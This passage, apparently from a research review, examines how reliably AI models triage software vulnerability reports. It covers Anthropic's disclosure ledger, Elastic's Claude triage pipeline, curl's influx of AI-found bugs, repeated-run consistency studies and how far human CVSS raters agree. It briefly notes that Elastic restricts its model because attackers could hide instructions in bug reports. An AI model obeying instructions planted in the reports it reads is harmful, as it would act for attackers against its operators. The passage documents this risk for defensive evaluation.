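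Nobody outside Anthropic can trace individual disagreements further. Garrity points out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the company publishes severity levels without the CVSS vectors behind them, and that the raters may not have used the same standard. The May result is the best single estimate because it is based on 1,752 findings. When Claude rated a finding High or Critical, reviewers agreed that it was at least High just over 60% of the time.

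### VulnCheck's criticism

The most detailed criticism of the programme came on 9 November in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and Anthropic sells the models, so both have a commercial interest in how the programme is judged. VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and knew of attacks on only two of them. Of the 37,966 findings, he counted 217 as fixed, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. He asked how the true positive rate could have risen from 90.8% to 94.2% at the same time.

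The figure of 217 counts only fixes marked in Anthropic's public ledger, which hides most details of a finding until its disclosure period ends. Anthropic's dashboard, which presumably also counts fixes that are not yet public, lists 629. Neither number measures triage well, since a volunteer maintainer may have no time to repair a flaw that is real and severe. In May Anthropic attributed the small number of patches partly to overloaded maintainers and partly to the 90 days they usually get to prepare a fix. The 90-day period no longer explains missing patches for flaws reported before August.

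Anthropic defines a ledger entry marked "duplicate" as one that matches another of its own findings, but VulnCheck read the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Two reports of the same real bug are both true positives, which explains how duplicates and the true positive rate could rise together.

The complaint about duplicates is still fair from the maintainers' point of view. Poireault (2026) recounts in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that in October Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports straight to maintainers who had asked for them. The November dashboard shows 3,225, because Anthropic had stopped counting duplicates and some withdrawn findings. So perhaps a third of those reports were duplicates or should not have gone out. Spotting duplicates is an ordinary part of triage, and here the maintainers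 had to do it.

### Elastic's triage of incoming reports

Elastic has to judge reports that other people submit to its bug bounty programme. The programme used to receive 600 to 850 reports a year, but it received more than 1,390 in the first half of 2026. Elastic attributes the rise to AI-generated reports. A senior engineer needs 30 to 60 minutes to judge a typical report.

Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes the system that the company built in response. HackerOne, the platform that hosts the programme, first filters reports with its own AI. Claude then takes each remaining report through eight stages:

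1. Summarise what the reporter claims.
2. Decide whether it is a security problem or a misunderstanding of how the product works.
3. Work out who could realistically exploit it, and whether that person already has equivalent access.
4. Check that Elastic still supports the affected product and version.
5. Score the flaw with CVSS 3.1.
6. Decide whether a machine could reproduce it.
7. Recommend reproducing it, accepting it as theoretical, rejecting it or asking for more information.
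8. Look for signs that the analysis has simply adopted the reporter's view.

Stage three requires the facts that Claude lacked in the Temporal and MinIO cases. Elastic also supplies rules about its own products. For example, some of the products fetch data from other servers by design, which an outsider can easily mistake for a flaw.

Elastic calls the next step an adversarial review. Claude rereads the original report under separate instructions, then makes its own assessment and assigns a CVSS score before it sees the first analysis. It can agree with that analysis, adjust the result or disagree. If it disagrees, the process stops and the report goes to an engineer. In testing, the review caught problems in roughly 15% of cases, such as a privileges rating that made an attack look too easy.

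If the analysis recommends it, the system tries to reproduce the flaw on a temporary virtual machine that shuts down within 30 minutes. About half of these attempts confirm the finding. The others often fail because the reporter tested an old version or because the supposed flaw is expected behaviour. Processing a typical report costs about $2. An engineer still makes every final decision, and Claude cannot send anything outside the company, partly because an attacker could hide instructions to the model in a report.

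Elastic compared the system's recommendations with its engineers' decisions on 764 past reports. They matched 85% of the time on whether to accept a report. Elastic gives no comparable figure for severity, although the system also produces CVSS scores.

The 85% figure is probably somewhat too high, because Elastic had tuned the rules on its whole history of about 3,300 reports, and the 764 reports seem to come from the same history. The system had been handling new reports for several weeks when Elastic described it, but the company had not yet published results for them.

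The figure also does not show how often the system rejected a valid report, which is the more dangerous mistake. Elastic's results on a smaller sample of 300 reports allow a rough estimate. After five rounds of changes, accuracy on that sample had risen from 75% to 84%, and precision from 52% to 68%. Suppose the system accepted 90 of the 300, in line with the 70% of reports that it usually rejects:

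- Correctly accepted: 0.68 × 90 ≈ 61
- Wrongly accepted: 90 − 61 = 29
- All errors: 0.16 × 300 = 48
- Wrongly rejected: 48 − 29 = 19

On these assumptions, the sample held 80 valid reports and the system rejected 19 of them, nearly a quarter. Rejecting all 300 reports would have been correct for 73% of them, so the system's 84% accuracy is only about 11 percentage points better. The true numbers could be quite different, because Elastic chose the 300 to represent different kinds of report and does not state how many the system accepted.

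The errors varied with the type of flaw. The system accepted too many reports of injection, where an attacker puts commands into a program's input. It rejected too many reports of cross-site scripting, where an attacker adds code to a web page that other people open. Access control was the hardest type, which is consistent with the Temporal and MinIO cases. Some of these weaknesses were not apparent in the sample of 300 and appeared only when Elastic ran the system on its full history.

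Elastic considers the reporter's framing the largest source of wrong decisions, for both people and models. In over 30% of analyses, early versions of the system repeated the report's language without checking it. Models had similar trouble with bug bounty reports in the benchmarks. The most helpful change was giving the system Elastic's past acceptance rate for each type of report, so that it required stronger evidence for types that were rarely valid. The drawback is that valid reports of those types also need stronger evidence.

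Elastic argues that the system can handle most reports while the difficult 15% go to engineers. But Elastic could identify the 15% on which Claude and the engineers disagreed only because the engineers had already decided those cases. The adversarial review also objected in about 15% of cases, but Elastic does not show that these were the same cases. If the system and its reviewer make the same mistake, neither will flag it, and the engineer will receive the report with a confident explanation attached.

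Less is public about Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company that used Mythos Preview on its own systems. Anthropic reports that Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them High or Critical, and considers the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers. Anthropic gives neither rate. A company examining its own systems has the advantage of already knowing who holds which credentials.

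### curl on the receiving end

During 2025 people sent curl so many worthless AI-written reports that the project closed its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. When the project returned to HackerOne in March, the reports were good and were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026). By May curl was receiving more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to a post by Stenberg that Willison (2026) quotes.

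Reports to curl rose again in October 2026, to about ten a day over one weekend and the days after it (Stenberg, *Daniel's week*, 24 October 2026). The 14 October release had fixed 24 vulnerabilities, a record for curl, and by 24 October the team had confirmed 13 more. Curl had received hundreds of reports over the preceding few months, and Stenberg (2026) writes in *ignore the slop* that all of them involved AI in some way. Invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Models were still poor at telling a bug from a vulnerability and at rating severity, but he adds that human reporters are too.

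The better reports take longer to deal with. In a talk that month, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Stenberg (2026) said each report takes hours to days of work, mostly to understand the problem and decide whether it affects security. The repair is usually quick. He also cited an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in engineers' time.

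Most of the flaws are minor, but the curl team cannot ignore so many of them. The team brought its October release forward to fix one flaw that it rated High. *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that this was only the third flaw to receive that rating since 2021.

On 26 October curl began handling Low and Medium reports in public, so that more people could help, and kept only High and Critical ones private. The danger is that somebody will mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and publish it. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, Stenberg (2026) considers this unlikely, because the team had quickly placed over 90% of recent submissions below High and reporters almost never understate a problem. The policy therefore depends on reporters, and the models they use, continuing to overstate severity rather than understate it. Under this policy, a model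 that was better calibrated on average but sometimes rated a serious flaw as Low would be more dangerous than one that exaggerates.

Shortly afterwards, on 5 November, curl received 45 vulnerability reports and a separate list of 23 ordinary bugs, all found by a model and sent without human review. They came from OSS Scanner, a service that sends findings straight to projects that sign up. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) introduced the service because Anthropic did not have enough people to check all the findings. Claude had rated one of the vulnerabilities Medium and the other 44 Low. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the curl team's initial verdict on all 45.

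| curl's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, severity Low | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The "completely wrong" report had the problem backwards, and its proposed patch would have created the vulnerability it warned about.

Curl confirmed 41 of Claude's 45 findings (91%) as genuine problems, which is close to the confirmation rate that Anthropic's outside firms reported, but only five (11%) as vulnerabilities. Claude's severity rating matched curl's in four cases. Claude had itself separated vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs, but curl reclassified 36 of its vulnerabilities as ordinary bugs. Stenberg describes the problems in these reports as more theoretical than those that users report, which come from something going wrong in practice.

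The 11% is not a fair estimate for other software, because researchers have examined curl more closely than almost any other program, leaving few serious flaws to find, and the team had recently raised its standard for what counts as a Low vulnerability. The same pattern appeared outside Anthropic's service. In June an engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week on curl's code, presumably with OpenAI's models, and listed 22 issues. About a week later, Stenberg's *Daniel's week* of 12 June 2026 recorded one of them as a confirmed vulnerability.

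Stenberg thought the 45 reports were of high quality, but that far too many described bugs as vulnerabilities. He also wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings remained this trivial. The team fixed 30 of the 41 genuine problems within two weeks.

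## How much do the answers change when the same model is run again?

When a model is asked whether a suspected flaw is real, it usually gives the same verdict on every run for more than 90% of cases. Most of those cases are easy rejections, though, and the list of findings the model accepts changes much more. In the largest test of such verdicts, fewer than a quarter of the locations the model reported in any run appeared in all ten. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for CVSS ratings and SSVC actions with 2026 models.

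Only two of the repeated-run studies below test triage, where a model judges a finding from another source. Most of the others test detection, where a model searches code for flaws. Detection results are weaker evidence about triage because the model can vary in where it looks as well as in what it concludes.

### Four measures of consistency

Suppose a model assigns SSVC actions to five findings and does so three times with identical input.

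| Finding | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Same every time? | Pairs of runs that agree | Flips that cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Act | Act | Act | Yes | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| B | Attend | Track\* | Attend | No | 1 of 3 | 2 |
| C | Track | Track | Track | Yes | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| D | Track | Track\* | Track | No | 1 of 3 | 0 |
| E | Track | Track | Track | Yes | 3 of 3 | 0 |
| Total | | | | 3 of 5 (60%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 2 of 15 (13%) |

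The share of unanimous cases is 60%. Pairwise agreement, which compares the runs two at a time, is 73% across 15 comparisons, three per finding. The flip rate is the remaining 27%. The threshold lies between Track\* and Attend, the lowest action that requires more than monitoring. In two of finding B's three comparisons, the runs fall on opposite sides of this threshold. Finding D flips just as often, but only between two levels of monitoring.

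Changes between runs matter most to a team when they cross its threshold. Every change to a yes-or-no verdict crosses it, but many changes to a score or a choice among four actions don't, and these are harmless.

Unanimity also depends on the number of runs. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to a yes-or-no question nine times in ten, and each run is independent. Any two runs then agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Three runs all agree 73% of the time, five runs 59% and ten runs 35%, although the model is equally consistent in each case. Pairwise agreement stays at 82% however many runs there are, so it is the better measure for comparing studies, but most of the studies report unanimity.

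### Why the overall score can stay the same

*Patch-to-PoC* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel, then repeated the test with identical settings. The success rate fell from 56% to 52%, but the outcome changed for 18 flaws. The agents reproduced 11 flaws only on the first run and seven only on the second, so the gains offset most of the losses in the overall rate.

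A model's answers can change between runs while its total number of correct answers stays the same. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on the code of four WordPress plugins, each with one known vulnerability. It used five prompts on each plugin and ran each of the 20 combinations three times. The table shows the share of combinations in which each model found the known vulnerability, and the share with the same result on all three runs.

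| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Same result every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | 50% | 45% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 45% | 50% | 45% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55% | 70% | 65% | 75% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 50% | 35% | 60% | 75% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 35% | 35% | 35% | 50% |
| Qwen 3 Coder Next | 35% | 30% | 45% | 50% |

Qwen 3.5 succeeded in seven of the 20 combinations in each of its three runs, but not the same seven each time. Ten combinations succeeded in some runs and failed in others. These account for at least 10 of Qwen's 21 successes, leaving at most 11 for combinations that succeeded in all three runs, so there can be no more than three such combinations. MiniMax's score ranged from 35% to 60% between runs, but its results on individual combinations were more consistent than Qwen's.

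Gemini was consistent in 95% of the combinations, but its scores imply that it found the vulnerability every time in nine of them and missed it every time in ten. All six models missed the flaw in one plugin on every attempt, so a quarter of the combinations count as consistent for every model. Without that plugin, Qwen 3.5 was consistent in only five of the other 15 combinations.

The averaged F1 scores in the main SSVC study hide flips in the same way. Al Haddad and colleagues combined the scores from their three trials with a harmonic mean, 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c), and present the result as a sign of both consistency and accuracy. A low score in one trial pulls a harmonic mean down more than it would an ordinary average.

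Variation between trials lowers the harmonic mean of the F1 scores only slightly. Three trials at 0.79 have a harmonic mean of 0.79, and trials at 0.90, 0.79 and 0.68 have one of 0.78, so a reader could not tell the two cases apart in practice. More importantly, each F1 score combines results for hundreds of CVEs, so no average of the three scores can show how many answers changed between trials.

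### Verdicts on whether a finding is real

The best evidence about triage comes from a system built at IBM Research. In *The History Is the Detector*, Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026) turned the fixes for past CVEs into rules for a scanner that marks suspicious places in code. A language model then reads each marked place and makes the first decision in triage, which is whether it is a bug or a false alarm. The model can also answer "unknown".

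The team ran the system ten times with gpt-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on an old version of Pillow, a Python image library. The rules and an automatic filter don't use a language model, so every run gave gpt-5-mini the same 8,115 candidates in the same batches, and any difference between runs had to come from its verdicts.

The model gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 93.1% of the candidates. For 6.3%, or 509 candidates, it switched between "bug" and "false alarm", and the few others changed only because it sometimes answered "unknown". In each run, the model reported between 125 and 147 distinct locations as bugs. It reported 243 distinct locations across the ten runs, of which 56 appeared in every run and 55 appeared in one.

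Both results are possible because the model rejects almost everything. On an average run it judged about 233 candidates to be bugs, or 2.9% of the total. Rejecting a harmless line of code ten times out of ten counts as perfect agreement, and thousands of such lines keep the overall figure above 90%. A program that rejected every candidate would reach 100%. The 243 locations leave out everything that the model always rejected, so they contain most of the disagreement and little of the easy agreement. (There are fewer unstable locations than unstable candidates because several candidates can point to the same place.)

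The second result matters more to a team that runs the model once. The team would receive about 134 locations, of which 56 (42%) appeared in all ten runs. It would miss another 109 that the model reported in other runs. Comparing only the totals would not reveal this, because the number of findings hardly changes between runs.

Some of the unstable locations were real vulnerabilities. Pillow's developers later disclosed and fixed 21 vulnerabilities that were present in this version. Only five reached the language model, because the rules or the filter missed the others. The model reported four of the five at least once in ten runs, but a typical run reported only one. Five flaws are a very small sample, nobody has confirmed most of the 243 locations, and the study covers only one project and a small model. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model will report real vulnerabilities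 consistently.

The other test of triage verdicts concerns agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code that give an AI agent new abilities. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used automatic scanners to flag suspicious skills, then had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, decide whether each was vulnerable or benign. They set the temperature to 0, which is supposed to remove most of the randomness.

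The verdict changed between three identical runs for 11 of 200 skills (5.5%), and between three differently worded prompts for 18 (9%). Seven skills changed in both tests, so 22 (11%) changed in at least one. If the two kinds of change were unrelated, only about one skill would be expected to change in both (11 × 18 / 200). The same borderline skills seem to be unstable whether or not the prompt changes.

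The study's main text says the repeated runs covered all the flagged skills, but its appendix gives the count out of 200. If only 200 skills were rerun, the true rate behind the 5.5% could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 10%. The 5.5% also isn't directly comparable with the 6.9% of Pillow candidates that changed in any way, because those candidates were run ten times and the skills only three, which gave the candidates more chances to change.

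Flips on this scale barely affect the study's estimate that 26.1% of skills are vulnerable. In the worst case Liu and colleagues consider, unstable verdicts would change it by about 1.4 percentage points. That is acceptable for a survey, but instability is a bigger problem for a developer whose skill a marketplace blocks on one run and would have approved on the next.

Answers vary more between runs when there are more possible answers. *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (2026) ran models three times on two sets of Python code and asked for the type of weakness, a label that CVE records also carry. The models had to find the weakness themselves, so the task was partly detection. The share of cases with three identical answers ranged from 82%, for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on one set, to 8%, for the much smaller DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on the other.

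The 8% is closer to the yes-or-no results than it looks. A model that picked at random between "vulnerable" and "benign" would give three identical answers 25% of the time, but one that picked at random from 50 types of weakness would almost never do so. The ranking of the models is more informative. It was nearly the same on both sets of code (rank correlation 0.96), so some models do appear to be steadier than others. All the models were less steady on the same one of the two sets, so a consistency figure also depends on the cases.

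### Searching for flaws

Snyk, which sells code-scanning software, asked whether a model finds the same bugs each time it reviews the same code. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) tested five set-ups of Anthropic's Claude models on ten small JavaScript projects, five times each. They used the output of Snyk's own scanner as the reference, because it follows fixed rules and returns the same 44 findings every time.

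Claude's findings were much more consistent between runs when they matched those of Snyk's scanner. Of the 158 findings that matched, 134 appeared in all five runs. Of the 161 that did not, 80 appeared in only one run and 22 in all five. These totals count each set-up separately, so the same flaw can be counted up to five times.

Recurrence does not reliably separate real flaws from false alarms, so a team cannot filter out the false alarms just by discarding findings that appear only once. A finding that does not match Snyk's product is also not necessarily wrong. In one project, all 25 Claude runs reported an SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker alter a database query. Snyk's scanner had not reported it, but Snyk's researchers think Claude was probably right. In another project, all 25 runs also reported an SQL injection, but the code only printed the query and never sent it to a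 database.

The scoring also exaggerates the contrast. A finding matched the reference if Claude named the right type of vulnerability, even if it gave a different file or line. An unmatched finding counted as a repeat only if the type, file and line were the same. If Claude reported the same unmatched flaw at line 40 on the first run and at line 42 on the second, the benchmark would record two findings, each seen once. Some of the 80 may therefore be repeats, although the study does not show how many.

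Most of the instability came from three of the five set-ups. The two that used Claude Opus 4.6 produced 11 unmatched findings, of which one appeared in just one run. The other three, which used Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, produced 150, of which 79 appeared in just one run. Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort had the most one-off findings, 37 out of 60, but its F1 score had a standard deviation of only 0.9 percentage points across the runs, so the score alone would again not have shown the changes.

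*Silent Failures in LLM Vulnerability Detection*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, is by far the largest of the detection studies. It ran 50 models ten times each on 50 CVEs, for 25,000 attempts. The strongest model would find an average of 26.7 of the 50 flaws in a single pass. But the researchers deliberately picked CVEs that models find on some runs and miss on others, so this figure does not describe ordinary cases, and the sample overstates how often results change between runs.

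The selection does make the benchmark useful for studying how detection fails. The results varied more than they would if every attempt were independent and had the same chance of success. This matters for a team that hopes to calculate its risk from a few trial runs. If a model misses a flaw half the time and the runs are independent, it will miss the flaw on five runs in a row only about 3% of the time. With the extra variation, long streaks of misses are more common, so the actual risk is higher than 3%.

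### Disagreement between tools

Some teams use a second AI tool to check the first, but different tools can report very different findings. Markovic (2026), in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings*, reports a test in which three AI scanners examined the same code and agreed on 5% of their findings. One scanner, run three times, reproduced only 17% of its own findings. Contrast Security, which ran the test, sells a competing way to find and block attacks, so it has an interest in making AI scanners look unreliable.

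The 17% repeat rate helps to explain the 5% agreement between scanners. If a scanner repeats so few of its own findings, different scanners are unlikely to agree on many, even if they are equally good at recognising flaws. A test that runs several tools only once each cannot separate real differences between them from run-to-run variation.

Wu and colleagues' Pillow data include ten runs of gpt-5-mini and one run each of six other models on the same 8,115 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reported 127 locations, and a single run of gpt-5-mini included 78% of them. Two runs of gpt-5-mini overlapped by 79%. Switching from gpt-5-mini to a larger model from the same company therefore changed the list about as much as running gpt-5-mini again.

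The number of reported locations varied far more between models than between runs of gpt-5-mini. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported eight, Alibaba's Qwen3.6 31 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 36, compared with an average of 134 for gpt-5-mini. Run-to-run variation cannot explain the gap between eight and 134, because gpt-5-mini never reported fewer than 125. The models seem to require very different amounts of evidence before they call something a bug. The counts do not show which model was right, but a team that changed models would get a very different workload from the same scanner output.

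The same team also compared complete tools on wolfSSL, an encryption library, using 64 vulnerabilities that its developers fixed later.

| Tool | Vulnerabilities found, out of 64 |
|---|---|
| IBM's system with gpt-5-mini | 33 |
| OpenAI's Codex security scanner | 22 |
| Anthropic's open-source scanner | 15 |
| Visa's scanner | 3 |

With a second model added, IBM's system found 35 flaws. The other three tools found eight that it had missed, and none of the tools found another 21. IBM's researchers were testing their own system on one program that suited it, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere. The eight extra flaws show that tools can complement one another, but the comparison gives only one result per configuration, and IBM's system might have found some of the eight if the team had run it again.

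### The missing figures for severity and urgency

None of these studies covers how severe a confirmed flaw is or how soon to act on it, the questions that take up most of triage. This gap is easy to overlook because there is so much research on accuracy. Ullah and colleagues recorded 13 kinds of information about each of the 23 studies in their review, but did not include run-to-run agreement.

Consistency on yes-or-no questions is a poor guide to consistency on full CVSS vectors. The eight ratings in CVSS 3 allow 2,592 different vectors. If each rating matched between two runs 98% of the time, and the mismatches were independent, the whole vector would match only 85% of the time (0.98⁸). At 95% per rating, it would match 66% of the time.

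Some of those changes would leave the severity level the same, just as some flips in the SSVC judgements leave the action the same. Only repeated runs can show how often a score or an action crosses a team's threshold.

Al Haddad and colleagues have already collected the data for a first estimate. They ran 165,888 queries, three for each of 55,296 combinations of CVE, model, prompt and organisation, so counting how often the answers differ would require no new runs. The result would describe only the older models in that study, and an estimate for current models would require running the test again.

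## How consistent are human analysts on the same task?

Human analysts are inconsistent too. When researchers asked CVSS users to rate the same flaws again after nine months, 43% of the severity levels changed. A model whose ratings vary between runs may therefore be no worse than the people it would replace. Jafarikhah and colleagues cite human inconsistency as a reason to automate scoring, but they did not measure whether their six models give the same ratings when run again.

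Human ratings of the same flaw can vary in three distinct ways. One analyst can change their mind, two analysts can disagree, and two organisations can rate the flaw differently because they rate for different purposes. Only the first is directly comparable to running one model twice. Two analysts who disagree are more like two different models, and two organisations are more like models with different instructions and information.

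### One person, nine months apart

*Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 196 people who had been using CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each person rated four flaws from short descriptions. Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of the same flaws again, mixed with two new ones.

| Flaw | Same level | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
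| Cross-site scripting stored on a web page | 19 | 5 | 8 |
| Server that reveals its software version | 21 | 5 | 6 |
| Memory error in Adobe Acrobat | 15 | 6 | 6 |
| Login cookie without a standard protection | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| Total | 67 | 24 | 27 |

The finding usually quoted from this study is that 68% of participants changed at least one level. The share of ratings that changed is lower, at 43% (51 of 118). The two figures are consistent, because if each rating independently has a 43% chance of changing, about 68% of people will change at least one of two (1 − 0.57²). Ratings went up about as often as down, so the changes look more like noise than the result of something everyone had learned in the meantime.

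The 43% figure is probably too high for everyday work. The team chose the scripting and Acrobat flaws for the repeat test because these had produced more disagreement than similar flaws. The other two are weaknesses that help an attacker but do not allow an attack on their own, and some participants thought CVSS should not cover them. Participants also had only a short description, whereas analysts usually know more about the flaws they rate.

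Nobody has published the equivalent figure for a model. The much lower flip rates for models' yes-or-no verdicts, many of them on easy cases, do not show that models rate severity more consistently than people do. Wunder and colleagues published their descriptions and data, so someone could test a current model on the same four flaws.

Even that comparison would be imperfect, because nine months is long enough for a person to forget the first answer. An analyst who sees the same report twice in one afternoon will probably remember it and repeat the rating. A model normally starts each run with no record of the last one, so it can rank two copies of a report differently in the same day's queue.

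### Two people, one description

Wunder and colleagues also compared participants with one another. For a flaw in Google Chrome, about 70% said the attack comes over the network and 30% said it is local. Two participants picked at random would therefore agree about 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Participants split about 60 to 40 on scope for all five flaws examined, so two of them would agree about 52% of the time. One participant likened asking 10 people for their opinion to tossing 10 coins.

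These were again difficult cases, because the team asked experienced scorers which ratings caused arguments and then tested those. For an earlier survey, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, Holm and Afridi chose most of the vulnerabilities at random. The survey used an older version of CVSS, and 38% of the ratings gave a different severity level from the NVD's.

In the 2023 study, people who had used CVSS for longer were no more accurate than newer users. People who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. This suggests that part of the disagreement comes from people applying different rules, which an employer can fix.

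*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol for payments by AI agents, shows how well people can agree under better conditions. Eight raters practised on two examples, then rated threats to the protocol using a fixed rubric that included the CVSS 4.0 properties. The researchers calculated severity levels from these ratings. Pairs of raters agreed on the level 92% of the time across 25 threats, and 111 of 120 ratings gave the same level as the original rater's. The 92% is not corrected for chance agreement, which would be high if most threats had the same level. The study also covers only one system, and two raters can reach the same level with different vectors.

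The published test of analyst agreement on SSVC is small and old. It appears in *Evaluation of the Draft Trees*, by CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helped to create SSVC. Six analysts, all working from the same fact sheet, judged nine CVEs twice, once as the software's supplier and once as an organisation using it. CERT/CC measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is related to Cohen's kappa but works for more than two raters.

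| Judgement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|
| State of exploitation | 0.81 |
| Technical impact | 0.68 |
| Exposure of the system | 0.48 |
| Harm to the mission | 0.15 |
| Harm to safety | 0.12 |
| Result as supplier | 0.23 |
| Result as user | 0.30 |

These figures may be too high, because five of the six analysts had written the system and CERT/CC calculated kappa after the group had discussed its differences. In other ways they understate agreement. Kappa treats a disagreement between "none" and "minor" the same as one between "none" and "catastrophic", and on safety no two analysts were more than two steps apart on a five-step scale. CERT/CC's method also seems to count two analysts as disagreeing on the result if they reached the same action by different paths through the tree. CERT/CC made about ten changes after the test but did not repeat it.

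The models that Al Haddad and colleagues tested had a kappa of 0.06 to 0.10 for SSVC actions at the power company. This is about a third of the human figure, but the two are not directly comparable. The human figure measures agreement among analysts, while the model figure measures agreement with a reference that combines CISA's labels with an assumed level of harm for an invented company. The decision trees also differ. The ranking of the judgements is more informative. People and models both did best on the state of exploitation and worst on harm, although the analysts judged harm to the mission and to safety separately and the models judged harm as a single question. Public evidence can show whether attackers are using a flaw, but harm depends on facts about the particular organisation.

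### Two organisations, one CVE

*The Cathedral and the Bazaar of Software Vulnerabilities* (Zhang, Massacci and Zhang, 2026) compared CVSS ratings for 44,180 CVEs that both the NVD and the issuing organisation, such as a software maker or security company, had scored by January 2025. For 73% of the issuers, the median CVE had at least one rating that differed from the NVD's. In the slightly smaller set that the paper used to analyse causes, the final scores differed for about 61% of CVEs.

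Some of these differences are mistakes, but many are not. Zhang and colleagues asked the NVD, six issuers and seven other experts to explain them, and listed eight causes, the first being that a difference may be correct. For example, a Linux distributor may turn on a protection that the original developers leave off, which makes the same flaw harder to exploit in its product. Issuers may also have internal information that the NVD lacks. When one CVE covers both an easy attack and a difficult one, organisations may score different attacks.

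Zhang and colleagues studied a 2019 flaw in runC, a program that starts isolated software containers. They asked two analysts who had carried out the attack to rate the flaw, then compared the analysts' CVSS vector with the published ones. The vectors differed only in the two ratings below. Each score is calculated from its vector with the CVSS formula.

| Source | Attack complexity | Privileges required | Score |
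|---|---|---|---|
| NVD and Canonical | Low | None | 8.6 |
| Red Hat | High | None | 7.7 |
| SUSE | High | Low | 7.5 |
| Analysts who carried out the attack | Low | High | 7.7 |

The two analysts rated the required privileges as high because the attacker needs full control inside the container. None of the four published vectors has that rating. Red Hat's vector differs from the analysts' on both properties but produces the same score, so matching scores do not prove that two raters agree about the flaw.

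Disagreement seems to have fallen since. On a looser measure, the share of issuers that typically differ from the NVD dropped from 48% to 16% in the data from February 2025 to March 2026. Zhang and colleagues think better descriptions may have helped. However, this measure counts a CVE as agreement when the NVD has not published its own score, so part of the fall may have come from the NVD scoring fewer CVEs.

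### What disputed labels do to accuracy figures

Researchers measure a model's accuracy against labels that people wrote, so disagreement among people limits how accurate any model can appear. If 90% of the labels for a yes-or-no rating are right, a perfect model would appear to be 90% accurate. A model that is right 80% of the time would appear to be 74% accurate (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1) if its mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the labels.

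Zhang and colleagues found 159 groups of Microsoft CVEs with the same description, weakness type and product. Microsoft assigned different vectors within 75 of these groups, and the NVD did so within 62. The flaws may differ, but a model given only those fields cannot tell them apart. If it always gives the same answer for the same input, it will fail to match the assigned vector for at least one CVE in each group with differing vectors.

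A model's measured accuracy also depends on whose ratings are used as labels. Zhang and colleagues retrained an older language model that predicts CVSS ratings from descriptions and tested it separately on CVEs from different issuers. On CVEs from Wordfence, a security company for WordPress sites, its accuracy in predicting user interaction was about 40% below the published baseline. Wordfence and the NVD often disagree on that property. A model trained on one organisation's ratings partly learns that organisation's habits, so it scores higher when tested against ratings from the same organisation.

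The evidence on labels for full bug reports is limited but worrying. Feng and colleagues compared the score agreed on Huntr with the NVD's score for each of the four reports they gave to newer models.

| Report | Huntr | NVD |
|---|---|---|
| File overwriting | Same score | Same score |
| Command injection | 9.3 | 8.8 |
| Code injection | 9.4 | 9.8 |
| E-mail change without a password | 8.1 | 3.5 |

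Huntr and the NVD give different scores to three of the four reports, and two of those differences change the severity level. Huntr's label is negotiated between a vendor and a reporter, while the NVD rates from public information, so this is disagreement between organisations with different purposes. Four reports are too few to show how common it is. Feng and colleagues note that no benchmark records how far independent assessors disagree about the same report. The best models reach 50% accuracy on severity levels, but it is therefore unknown how many of their errors are on reports whose severity human assessors would also dispute.

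Disputed labels do not explain all of the models' errors. Random disagreement should raise ratings about as often as it lowers them, as it did in the repeat test, but the models rate too high more often than too low. Some of their answers also contradict examples in the CVSS standard.

### Whether human inconsistency excuses the model

An analyst who lacks a fact can look it up or ask a colleague. Most participants in Wunder and colleagues' survey said they usually consult a colleague when they are unsure, and 55% said colleagues always or often review their scores. None of these studies measured whether asking colleagues makes the ratings more consistent.

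CERT/CC's *Worked Example* gives a reason to think that analysts would agree more if they had fuller information. One of the nine SSVC cases was an insulin pump that an attacker could make deliver a dose. The harm depends partly on whether a hospital would notice its pumps were misbehaving, which the fact sheet did not say. CERT/CC thinks gaps like this probably caused the disagreement about safety, although it did not retest the case with the fact added.

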